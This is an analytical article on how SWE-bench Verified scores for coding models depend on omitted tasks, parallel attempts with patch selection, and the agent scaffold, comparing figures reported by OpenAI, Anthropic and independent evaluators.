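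Chance could explain part of this. The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points for a single run. If OpenAI's September score came from one run with a standard deviation of 1 point, that alone would give the estimate of 7 an error of about 10 tasks in either direction. Averaging several runs would reduce the error, but OpenAI did not say how many it made.

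The two scores give a best estimate of 29% for GPT-5 on the 23 missing tasks, but this is weak evidence that those tasks are hard. The 72.8% is more reliable as a score for GPT-5 on the complete set because it doesn't require any assumption about the missing tasks.

### What is known about the 23 tasks

OpenAI's list at least shows that the tasks are not a random sample. The software developer Simon Willison counted the tasks in Verified by project, which makes a comparison possible:

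| Project | Tasks in Verified | Omitted by OpenAI | Expected in a random 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 2 | 10.6 |
| sympy | 75 | 0 | 3.5 |
| sphinx | 44 | 4 | 2.0 |
| matplotlib | 34 | 7 | 1.6 |
| astropy | 22 | 3 | 1.0 |
| pylint | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| All others | 84 | 4 | 3.9 |

The 477-task subset omits a fifth of the matplotlib tasks and three of the ten from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, but fewer than one in a hundred Django tasks. Tasks from one project tend to rely on the same outside software, so a single incompatible package can probably disable several of them.

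This uneven selection is one possible reason for a low solve rate. If GPT-5 was worse at matplotlib and pylint tasks than at Django tasks, it would do worse than usual on the 23 tasks that failed to run, even if their difficulty had nothing to do with the failure. Scores for the whole benchmark cannot show whether GPT-5 was worse at matplotlib and pylint.

Results from other systems would help show whether these 23 tasks are harder than average. Vals AI reports 97% for Claude Opus 5 on Verified, which means 15 failures if it ran all 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were among these 23, the model solved the other 8. At least 8 of the tasks can therefore be solved on working machines, and the real number is probably higher, but this bound is too loose to show how hard they are relative to the average.

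No one seems to have published a tally of how systems did on the 23 tasks, but one would be fairly easy to make because Liu and colleagues had task-level results for many leaderboard submissions and OpenAI listed the exact tasks. If systems with total scores near 73% solved about 17 of the 23, OpenAI's new setup probably caused most of GPT-5's drop. If they solved about 7, the tasks themselves are hard.

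If the four tasks that also failed at Anthropic still didn't work at OpenAI in September, GPT-5 solved 7 of the remaining 19, or about 37%. Faults in those four tasks alone therefore cannot explain why its rate was so far below 75%.

### Epoch AI's 16 tasks made almost no difference

Epoch AI checked the effect of its own exclusions using GPT-5 Mini's published result from SWE-bench's bare-scaffold leaderboard, known as bash-only. That result covers all 500 tasks. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

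The two percentages imply that GPT-5 Mini solved about 10 of the 16 tasks, or 63%, close to its rate on everything else. Epoch AI only recalculated an existing result, so no new prompt, machine or run could have changed the score. Its 0.1-point effect is therefore much more trustworthy than the 2.1-point effect from OpenAI's two scores.

The effect of leaving tasks out depends on the model and on which tasks are left out. Epoch AI notes that leaving out the 16 tasks could raise a score by up to 3.2 points. A model that solved all 484 of the other tasks and none of the 16 would go from 96.8% to 100%. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect in practice, because at least one run in version 1 of the bash-only leaderboard solved 11 of the 16.

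No run in that version solved the other five. If GPT-5 Mini's result is from the same version, the model solved nearly all the excluded tasks that any run solved. The 16 would then consist of about 11 fairly easy tasks and five that are very hard or faulty, and GPT-5 Mini's success rate on them would match its overall rate partly by luck.

The scores with and without the exclusions would then no longer match for stronger models. Suppose a model solved all of Epoch AI's 484 tasks and the 11 excluded tasks that other models had solved, but not the remaining five. It would score 100% with the exclusions and 99.0% without them. That error is still small, but it could matter near the top of the scale, where several models are within a point of each other.

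Epoch AI's result does not show that OpenAI's omissions were harmless, because OpenAI left out a different, longer list of tasks and GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-5 Mini. If GPT-5 had solved the 23 omitted tasks at GPT-5 Mini's 63% rate on Epoch AI's list, its full score would have been about 74.4%, half a percentage point below the published score.

### GPT-5 against Claude Opus 4.1

That half point would have been enough to erase GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had released the same week. OpenAI presented GPT-5's 74.9% as the state of the art, 0.4 points above the 74.5% that Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports on all 500 tasks. Anthropic points out in its notes on the method that OpenAI's scores come from a subset of 477 tasks.

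Opus 4.1's score corresponds to 372.5 tasks, and GPT-5 had solved 357.3 before the missing ones were added. GPT-5 therefore had to solve more than 15 of the 23, or about two thirds, to stay ahead:

| Share of the 23 tasks that GPT-5 solves | GPT-5 on all 500 (%) | Difference from Opus 4.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5 | −3.0 |
| 29%, as the September score implies | 72.8 | −1.7 |
| 63%, like GPT-5 Mini on Epoch AI's list | 74.4 | −0.1 |
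| 75%, its usual rate | 74.9 | +0.4 |
| All | 76.1 | +1.6 |

With the score OpenAI itself published in September, the order reverses and Opus 4.1 leads by 1.7 points. The other way to match the tasks is to remove the 23 from Opus 4.1's total. If Opus 4.1 also solved about 7 of them, it would have scored 76.7% on OpenAI's 477 tasks, 1.8 points ahead of GPT-5.

Neither lead is good evidence that one model was better, since both are less than half of the roughly 3.8 points needed for statistical significance at scores near 75%. The setups also differed. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 only a command line and a file editor, while OpenAI gave GPT-5 the extra prompt about checking solutions. It is reasonable to conclude that the two models were about equal on this benchmark and that GPT-5's claim to first place depended on the missing tasks.

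The change of task set also makes GPT-5-Codex look worse than GPT-5. Its 74.5% in September is 0.4 points below the 74.9% OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August, but it beat GPT-5 by 1.7 points when OpenAI ran both on all 500 tasks. Neowin's article gives both 74.9% and 72.8% for GPT-5, a few paragraphs apart, without explaining why they differ. OpenAI's 2026 statement that progress had slowed still takes 74.9% as its starting point.

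## How much do parallel attempts add to a score?

On the day it released Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic published two scores for the model on the same 500 Verified tasks. The model scored 72.7% with single attempts and 80.2% when it attempted each task several times in parallel and a selection procedure chose one patch to submit. This 7.5-point difference is more than twice the largest error that the 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's evaluation could have caused in its score.

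### From several patches to one

In the procedure Anthropic describes, the model first makes several independent attempts at the task. Its output is partly random, so the patches differ. Anthropic then runs the project's existing tests and discards every patch that breaks one. Finally, an internal scoring model rates the remaining patches, and Anthropic submits the highest-rated one.

The username bug in Django shows what each step can do. One attempt might delete the dollar sign from the pattern instead of replacing it. The validator would then accept names with forbidden characters near the end, and Django's existing tests should catch that. Another attempt might fix only one of the two username checks. No existing test covers line breaks, so this patch would pass the filter, and the scoring model would have to score a complete fix higher.

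The system chooses one patch per task without using the hidden tests. The grader then receives only that patch, as it does for a single attempt.

Some systems use a vote instead of a scoring model. They may submit the answer that most attempts agree on, or have the model write its own tests and submit the patch that passes the most.

Averaging also requires many runs, but it makes the score steadier without raising its expected value, because every failed attempt counts in full. The 77.2% that Anthropic reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the average of ten single-attempt runs. Newer benchmarks also average runs, such as *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests longer engineering projects and uses the mean of eight trials per task as a model's score.

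Coverage, or pass@*k*, gives credit for a task if any of the *k* attempts solves it. A made-up benchmark of five tasks, with four attempts at each, shows how far the measures can differ:

| Task | Correct patches out of 4 | Single-attempt average | Selected patch | Any patch correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 100% | Correct | Yes |
| B | 3 | 75% | Correct | Yes |
| C | 2 | 50% | Correct | Yes |
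| D | 1 | 25% | Wrong | Yes |
| E | 0 | 0% | Wrong | No |
| Score | | 50% | 60% | 80% |

In task B, the only wrong patch breaks an existing test, so the filter removes it. In task C, the filter removes one wrong patch, and the scoring model ranks a correct patch above the other wrong one. In task D, all four patches pass the existing tests, and the scoring model ranks a wrong one highest. Coverage is higher than the selected score because the system generated a correct patch for task D but didn't select it.

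Coverage also depends on the number of attempts, *k*, so a coverage figure means little without it. For task D, two attempts drawn at random both fail with probability 3/6, so the task contributes 0.5 to pass@2. Over all five tasks, pass@2 is 67%, compared with 80% for pass@4.

The same 20 attempts would give a much lower score if a task counted only when every attempt solved it. In the example, this measure, pass^4, would be 20%, because only task A was solved all four times. Snorkel AI (2026) publishes the three-attempt version, pass^3, as a measure of reliability alongside pass@3 for its own coding benchmark.

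Choosing a patch at random would score 50% on average, the same as a single attempt. Choosing perfectly would score 80%. The quality of a selection rule is therefore the share of that gap it recovers:

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{selected}}-S_{\text{single}}}{S_{\text{coverage}}-S_{\text{single}}}$$

Here *R* is (60 − 50)/(80 − 50), or one third.

### Anthropic's paired scores

Anthropic published scores with and without parallel attempts for four models in 2025. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fair comparison uses the single-attempt score on the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's machines, rather than the 62.3% score that counts the other 11 tasks as failures. The last column shows how much selecting among parallel attempts reduced the number of failed tasks.

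| Model | Tasks | Single attempt (%) | Selected (%) | Gain (points) | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 500 | 72.5 | 79.4 | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 500 | 72.7 | 80.2 | 7.5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 4.8 | 21% |

For all four, Anthropic used existing tests to filter the attempts and an internal scoring model to rank the rest. The announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Notebookcheck reprints, adds that the scoring model resembled one Anthropic had used for science and mathematics questions. None of the announcements gives the number of attempts per task, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much extra computation the added points required.

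Each gain exceeds the roughly four points needed to rule out luck in a paired comparison at these scores. The gains also look fairly regular as a share of failures, with selection removing about a fifth to a quarter of failures each time, even as the single-attempt score rose from 64% to 77%. Four models from one company are not enough to establish a rule, and the number of attempts may have changed between releases.

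Results from Verdent, a company that sells a coding agent, hint at how many patches Anthropic sampled per task. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives 76.1% for pass@1 and 81.2% for pass@3. Verdent's tests included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Verdent did not select among candidates, so its pass@3 figure is coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of three attempts solved. Even with perfect selection, three attempts would have added only 5.1 points to Verdent's score. Anthropic gained 4.8 points with an imperfect rule, so it probably sampled more than three patches per task, unless its attempts varied much more than Verdent's did.

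Only Anthropic's system chose its answers without help, so its 82.0% is not directly comparable with Verdent's 81.2%. The appropriate comparison is between Verdent's single-attempt score and Anthropic's 77.2%.

Mixing the two kinds of score can overstate or understate progress between models. From Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, the single-attempt score rose by 4.5 points and the selected score by 1.8. Comparing the older model's single-attempt score with the newer model's selected score would show a rise of 9.3 points, about twice the single-attempt gain. The reverse comparison would make the newer model appear 3.0 points worse.

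Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* gives the model's score as 82%, which includes the gain from parallel attempts, while Techzine gives 77.2%. Techzine compares its figure with 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, a lead of 2.7 points. Comparing Neowin's figure with the same Opus 4.1 score would give a lead of 7.5 points, 4.8 of which come from the extra attempts.

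A published score may also come from parallel sampling. Anthropic's notes on Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe Agentless, which evaluators used for DeepSeek's R1, as a scaffold that samples 40 candidates and filters them with the project's existing tests. Because Agentless submits only one patch per task, a reader who sees only the final score could easily mistake it for the result of one attempt.

### What ten attempts bought in CodeMonkeys

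Anthropic doesn't report coverage, so its figures don't show how many correct patches the scoring model missed. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measures every stage of a similar system on Verified and reports its costs. The paper is from January 2025 and uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are outdated, but it remains one of the clearest accounts of where the extra points come from.

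CodeMonkeys starts by finding the relevant code. A cheaper model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reads every Python file in the project outside the test folders and marks those that might be relevant. Claude then ranks the marked files so that the most important ones fit into its prompt. The system does this once per task and shares the result among all the attempts.

Ten attempts then run independently. In each, Claude writes a test script meant to reproduce the bug, then a patch, and revises both after seeing the results of running them. Each of the two stages has a limit of eight rounds. The attempts produce ten patches and ten tests for every task.

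To choose a patch, the system runs all ten tests on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most. Claude then writes new tests to tell those three apart, looks at the results and picks one. Ehrlich and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones on the same candidates:

| How the system chooses one of ten patches | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8 |
| Claude reads the patches and picks one | 52.0 |
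| The patch that passes the most model-written tests | 53.0 |
| Claude reads the best three by those tests and picks one | 55.6 |
| Claude writes further tests for the best three and picks one | 57.4 |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 69.8 |

The first row is effectively the system's single-attempt score. The best method added 11.6 points and closed 48% of the gap between choosing an attempt at random and choosing perfectly. It also reduced failures by 21%, close to the reductions in Anthropic's results.

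CodeMonkeys produced at least one correct patch for 349 of the 500 tasks and submitted a correct one for 287, so for the other 62 it had a correct patch but submitted a wrong one. Better selection could recover some of these, but probably not all. When a hidden test requires wording or behaviour that the issue never mentions, one of ten patches may pass by luck, and the system has no information that would identify that patch as the correct one.

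Simply asking Claude to pick from all ten patches gave a score 5.4 points lower than the full method, with the same model and candidates. Two companies could therefore report "best of ten" scores that differ by that much only because they used different selection rules.

The whole run cost $2,291.90, or $4.58 per task. Writing the patches took 60% of the money and selection only 6%. The published breakdown also allows a rough estimate of what the additional attempts cost:

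| Stage | Ten attempts with selection | One attempt (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and ranking files | $354 | $354 |
| Writing tests and patches | $1,806 | $181 |
| Choosing a patch | $132 | – |
| Total | $2,292 | $535 |
| Tasks solved | 287 | 229 |

The estimate assumes that each attempt costs a tenth of the total for writing tests and patches. This is probably a little low for the first attempt, which includes the cost of loading text that later attempts reuse. By this estimate, one attempt costs about $2.30 for each task it solves. The other nine attempts and the selection cost $1,757 and solve 58 more tasks, or about $30 for each extra task. In total, the full process costs more than four times as much as one attempt and solves a quarter more tasks.

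Ehrlich and colleagues also tried spending the money on fewer attempts with more rounds of revision in each. Past the first few rounds, configurations with similar costs had similar coverage. Their final scores could still differ, because a system that makes ten short attempts may choose a wrong one even when another is correct, while a single long attempt requires no selection.

### Selecting among different systems

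The candidates can come from more than one system. Ehrlich and colleagues combined CodeMonkeys' final patches with those of the four best entries on the Verified leaderboard in mid-January 2025, and called this pool the Barrel of Monkeys. Their selection method scored 66.2% on the pool, compared with 62.8% for the best of the five systems alone.

The pool's coverage was 80.8%, compared with 69.8% from ten attempts by CodeMonkeys, even though the pool had only five patches per task. Different systems fail on different tasks more often than repeated attempts by one system do. But a random choice from the pool would have scored 60.9%, and the selection method recovered only 27% of the possible gain over that, about half the share it recovered before.

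The 66.2% would be hard to place on a trend line for models, because the score depends on five systems from several developers and the $2,292 excludes the cost of running four of them. The 80.8% is a coverage figure, so it does not mean that anyone could solve four fifths of Verified in January 2025. Eight months later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 77.2% in single attempts.

### Should selected scores count?

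People who want to know what AI can do at any price have good reason to count parallel attempts. The system gets no answers from the hidden tests, and it produces one finished patch that someone could use. If a developer can fix 80% of the benchmark's bugs by spending more, the capability exists. A safety assessment that ignored it would underestimate what a company or government with a large budget could do.

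Selected scores have also given some indication of what later models could score in one attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70.3% with selection in February 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 passed that with single attempts three months later. Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% with selection, but four months later Sonnet 4.5 was still three points short of that with single attempts.

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) calls Anthropic's presentation arguably misleading because customers could not use the version of the model behind the higher scores. It proposes ignoring such scores unless the developer sells the same setup as a product. But it also calls them more useful than pass@10, because a system that picks one answer would benefit users if they could get it.

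Price is another objection. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes an agent that used OpenAI's o1 model to combine candidate solutions. The company tried simple methods such as majority voting but decided not to develop them further because the extra cost was unrealistic for everyday work. That is a reasonable objection to using the score as a guide to ordinary products, but it is weaker for safety, where a single costly success may matter. Prices also change quickly. Vals AI lists a cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, which scored 97% in September 2026 with a simple scaffold. CodeMonkeys spent more than three times as much per task to reach 57.4%.

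People read a trend line as improvement in models, but a developer could report a higher score from the same model by paying for twice as many attempts and selecting among them. If the developer doesn't disclose the number of attempts, readers can't subtract the effect. This seems a decisive reason not to mix selected and single-attempt scores on one line, but it doesn't make the selected scores wrong. They could form a separate line if developers disclosed the number of attempts and kept it fixed.

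Restricting a chart to single attempts does not hold computation constant either. Anthropic ran the Claude 4 models on Verified without extended thinking, the mode in which a model reasons at length before it acts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a thinking budget of 200,000 tokens and a prompt that encouraged it to use its tools more than 100 times. Some of its 4.5-point lead over Sonnet 4 in single-attempt scores may therefore come from doing more work within each attempt.

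McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that evaluators should report scores over a wide range of computing budgets and compare models at equal budgets. Evaluators could then measure separately how much a new model improves on an old one with the same number of tokens and how much a larger budget adds. This would serve both people who want to track models and those who worry about well-funded users. However, every model would need long, expensive runs on every task, and developers would have to disclose budgets they have mostly kept private.

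Their experiments also suggest that parallel attempts are not always the best use of a large token budget. With the total number of tokens fixed, splitting them among several attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tests where the model works in a lasting environment of files and tools, such as SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's gains don't contradict this, because it used more tokens in total when it added attempts. One longer attempt with the same number of tokens might have raised the score as much or more.

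In one of their setups, McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a row and told it after each one whether the answer was correct. A score from that setup is closer to coverage than to a selected score, because the grader identifies the right answer. Such results show whether a model can eventually find a solution when it can check its work reliably, which is rarely possible in real software projects.

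### Reporting in late 2026

Anthropic has published selected scores for only some of its models. It gave none in its August 2025 notes on Claude Opus 4.1, but published one again the next month for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview are averages over five trials. OpenAI no longer reports any Verified scores. It is unclear whether any major developer still publishes selected scores on SWE-bench in late 2026.

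Recent benchmarks mostly use other measures. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives each system 50 minutes per task and grades the one patch that exists at the deadline. Snorkel AI reports coverage and reliability separately, and OWE-Bench averages its eight trials.

Selection can now add little to strong models' scores on Verified. Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, which means it failed 15 tasks if Vals AI ran all 500. If selection removed a fifth to a quarter of those failures, as it did for the 2025 models, the score would rise by only 0.6 to 0.8 points. The gain may be even smaller, because many of the tasks that strong models still fail have faulty tests, and a selection rule cannot identify a patch that happens to pass them.

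## How much of a score comes from the scaffold?

The scaffold determines what a model can read, what it can run and when it has to stop. Changing it can move a score by more than 20 points, even when the model makes only one attempt at each task.

### From a single answer to a command line

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Their designs range from a fixed sequence of steps to a tree search over many possible patches, and they give the model anywhere from 0 to 37 tools to call. Most combine several of these designs. The Django username bug shows how differently they can use the same model.

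The oldest approach on SWE-bench is to retrieve files and ask the model for a whole patch in one response. A search program ranks the project's files by how well they match the text of the issue, and the top files go into the prompt. The model can't run code to test its fix, and if the search misses the file with the two username checks, the model can't open it.

Agentless is a fixed pipeline with separate stages for finding the code that needs changing, writing candidate repairs, and ranking them. The model responds to a prompt at each stage but never chooses the next step. For the Django bug, it would name the likely file and rewrite the pattern many times, and the ranking stage would select one version.

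In an agent loop, the model picks an action, sees the result and picks the next one. SWE-agent gives it a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search tool, and an editor that checks each change for coding errors. Brand and Denain write that these tools work better than ordinary shell commands. Anthropic built a simpler loop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and put a lot of work into making the tools hard to misuse. The editor replaces text only if it matches exactly one passage in the file, and otherwise returns an error so the model can try again. It also requires full file paths, because the model sometimes got its current folder wrong. This setup scored 49% on Verified in 2024, four points above the previous best.

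mini-SWE-agent, from the SWE-bench team, has no tools except bash, the standard Linux command line. To fix the username bug, the model would find the pattern with a search command and change it with a text-replacement command. The core of the agent is about 100 lines of Python, but the model still gets some help. SWE-bench's August 2025 post on GPT-5 prints the full prompt, which recommends reproducing the bug with a script, fixing the code, running the script again and testing edge cases. If a command prints more than 10,000 characters, the model sees only the beginning and the end. A run stops after 250 steps or $3 of spending.

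### One model in many scaffolds

OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved 2.7% of Lite tasks with an early retrieval scaffold and 28.3% with an agent system called CodeR. That is 8 of the 300 tasks versus 85. The two results may have used different versions of GPT-4, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain without the scaffold.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the 134 submissions on the Verified leaderboard, but could identify a single model for only 61. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 78 tasks, or 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest reported range, solving between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a difference of 29.8 points. For comparison, the top thirty submissions on the whole leaderboard were within 8.8 points of each other.

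Among models run in the same scaffold, the median range was 12.0 points. Comparing the two ranges does not establish that scaffolds matter more than models, because a range depends on which entries are in the sample and tends to grow with their number. Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula in which every model and every scaffold adds a fixed amount to the score. The fitted effects ranged over 37.6 points for scaffolds and 47.9 for models, and the formula explained 98.9% of the variation. The formula uses 16 numbers to describe only 20 scores, so the close fit is not strong evidence that it is right.

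If each scaffold really added a fixed amount, anyone could subtract it and recover a ranking of models. Liu and colleagues tested this with sets of two scaffolds and two models where the leaderboard has all four combinations. Writing $S(s,m)$ for the score of scaffold *s* with model *m*, the interaction is

$$I=[S(s_1,m_1)-S(s_2,m_1)]-[S(s_1,m_2)-S(s_2,m_2)]$$

The first bracket is one scaffold's lead over the other with the first model, and the second bracket is its lead with the second model. If the lead is the same for both models, *I* is zero. Redrawing the 500 tasks at random 100,000 times and recalculating *I* each time gave an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. Of the nine sets available, six had an interaction clearly different from zero, even after a correction for running nine tests.

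In two sets, the order of the scaffolds reversed when the model changed. Agentless did worse than EPAM's AI/Run agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but better with GPT-4o, an interaction of 15.1 points. The order of AutoCodeRover, another open-source system, and EPAM's agent also reversed, with an interaction of 16.6 points. A plausible reason is that a fixed pipeline helps a model that is poor at choosing its next step but restricts one that is good at it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attributes performance to the pairing of model and scaffold, and the reversals support that view.

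### Why the leaderboard overstates the effect

The leaderboard does not compare scaffolds under controlled conditions, because teams chose their own models and scaffolds, and some put far more effort than others into getting the two to work together. A high score may reflect that effort, or better access to the model, as well as the design of the scaffold.

EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a spread of 23.2 points under the same scaffold and model names. Liu and colleagues average the three, which puts EPAM 95 tasks ahead of SWE-agent with that model, compared with 51 tasks ahead with Claude Sonnet 4. If EPAM had made only its first submission, its lead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been 30 tasks and the interaction would have had the opposite sign. Resampling the tasks can't reveal this error from variation between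 submissions. The overall result is more robust than this one case, since five of the nine interactions were still significant when Liu and colleagues used each pair's best submission.

The same model name can also refer to different versions. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 without renaming it, and the leaderboard doesn't always include date labels. If the sample includes both versions under one name, some of the 29.8-point range comes from improvements in the model rather than the scaffold.

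The leaderboard also mixes single-attempt scores with scores from systems that choose among several attempts. Brand and Denain's estimate that a good scaffold can add up to 20% has the same problem. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 62.3% to about 70%, which came from parallel attempts. Another is DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools and 57.6% with Agentless, a scaffold that also samples many candidates. The 15.6-point median is therefore a fair summary of how much one model's scores vary on the leaderboard, but it probably overstates how much a different scaffold would add to a single-attempt score.

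OpenAI's comparison of two scaffolds for o3-mini avoids most of these problems. According to the *o3 mini system card*, the model scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with an internal set of tools for editing and debugging files. OpenAI ran both on the same 477 tasks and averaged the results of repeated attempts, without selecting among patches.

The two tests still differed in small ways. OpenAI ran the internal tools with a slightly different version of the model from the one it released. The averaging rules also differed. With Agentless, OpenAI left out attempts that produced no patch, unless all five produced none. If one attempt solved a task and the other four produced no patch, the task counted as fully solved instead of one-fifth solved. This rule can only have helped Agentless, so it does not explain the 22-point gap.

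The scaffold also determined whether o3-mini scored higher than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI's o1 scored 48% with Agentless, while o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. A later OpenAI chart shows 49.3% for o3-mini, so a trend line could use any of three official scores for the model.

### The bash-only track

The SWE-bench team created its bash-only track in 2025 to compare models without scaffold differences by running them all with mini-SWE-agent. In the developers' announcement, reprinted by hckrnws (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 has the top score, 65%, while most more elaborate agents score about 70% with the same model. Bash-only is now the default view of Verified on SWE-bench's website. In February 2026 the team ran the then-current models through it. Willison (2026) welcomed this in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because most published scores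 come from the companies that make the models.

The track has changed once in a way that could affect scores. In version 1, mini-SWE-agent looks for a command in the model's ordinary text and treats a reply with no command or two commands as a formatting error. Version 2 uses tool calling, a structured format for requesting actions. The SWE-bench team also set the temperature to zero in version 1 wherever the model allowed it, but leaves it at the default in version 2. The leaderboard shows the version next to each result.

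Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how much the new version adds. Scores can differ even within nominally the same scaffold. Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent, but it reports 69.0% for GPT-5, compared with 65% on SWE-bench's own track, and 33.6% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 26%. Different versions, settings or companies hosting the model may account for the gaps. Vals AI's own results also span a change of scaffold, because it was still running models in SWE-agent in 2025.

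A common scaffold can still put some models at a disadvantage, and gpt-oss-120b is an extreme case. OpenAI reports a score of 62.4% for it, 36 points above its bash-only score. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found a major cause in the published logs. The model had tried 860 times to call an editing tool that OpenAI had evidently trained it to use, but that mini-SWE-agent does not have.

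To find out which tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b expected, Mavrin then gave it prompts with no tools defined and recorded which ones it tried to call. He built a scaffold with those tools and the message format from the model's training. With this scaffold, the model scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, against OpenAI's published 60.7% and 53.2%. The high-effort score is not strictly for one attempt, because Mavrin restarted runs that exceeded the model's memory limit. He also did not run the smaller model in mini-SWE-agent, so the exact gain from the new scaffold is unknown. But the match at both settings is strong evidence that OpenAI's scores were real and that the bash-only track badly underestimates these models.

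Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that tailoring the scaffold to each model is also risky, because a developer can keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises.

### Developers' scores against the bare scaffold

For most leading models the gap is much smaller than for gpt-oss-120b. The table compares developers' single-attempt scores on Verified with scores in mini-SWE-agent, a bare scaffold. The mini-SWE-agent scores for the first two models come from SWE-bench's track, and the others from Vals AI. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) collects Anthropic's scores, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists those of GPT-5.2, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. The last column gives the share of mini-SWE-agent failures that the developer's setup removed.

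| Model | Developer's score (%) | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Gap (points) | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7 | 52.8 | 10.9 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 65 | 7.7 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8 | 69.0 | 3.8 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 4.5 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 3.2 | 15% |
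| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 4.0 | 17% |

The scaffold is not the only cause of these gaps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 63.7% covers the 489 tasks that ran on Anthropic's machines, while its 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent covers all 500. On the same 489 tasks, the gap would be between 9.7 and 12.0 points, depending on how many of the other 11 the model solved with mini-SWE-agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 77.2% also reflects its large thinking budget.

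The gap between OpenAI's scores for GPT-5 and those from other evaluators depends on which two scores are compared. OpenAI's 72.8% on all 500 tasks is 3.8 points above Vals AI's result. OpenAI's earlier 74.9% on 477 tasks is 9.9 points above the 65% from SWE-bench, which ran the model at medium reasoning effort while OpenAI used high. Wizwand's *Software Engineering Issue Resolution on SWE-bench 500 (test)* also lists GPT-5 at 71.8% with OpenHands, a fuller open-source agent. Epoch AI puts the largest effect of switching scaffolds at 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a weaker model.

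As a rough guide, models from 2025 scored about 4 to 11 points higher with a leading developer's own setup than with the bare scaffold. For models from early 2026, the gap was about 2 to 6 points. Each gap has an error of around two points, so the ranges are more reliable than the individual rows.

The advantage does not always carry over to the tools that developers sell. When Vals AI ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the model scored 85.8%, compared with 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Both products worked much faster. Codex took under two minutes per task and cost $0.65, while mini-SWE-agent took seven minutes and cost $1.36. A product that stops early to save time and money may lose a few points on a benchmark that scores only the final patch. But speed doesn't fully explain the lower scores, because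 GPT-5.5 took almost seven minutes in a third product, Factory, and scored only 76.2%.

### Three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment on a repaired set of 642 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark. The experiment tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds each, with the same tasks, machines and 50-minute time limit for every combination. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, don't have this limit and add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

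| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | Spread (points) | Failed tasks, worst and best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 | 28 and 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 | 26 and 15 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 | 102 and 54 |

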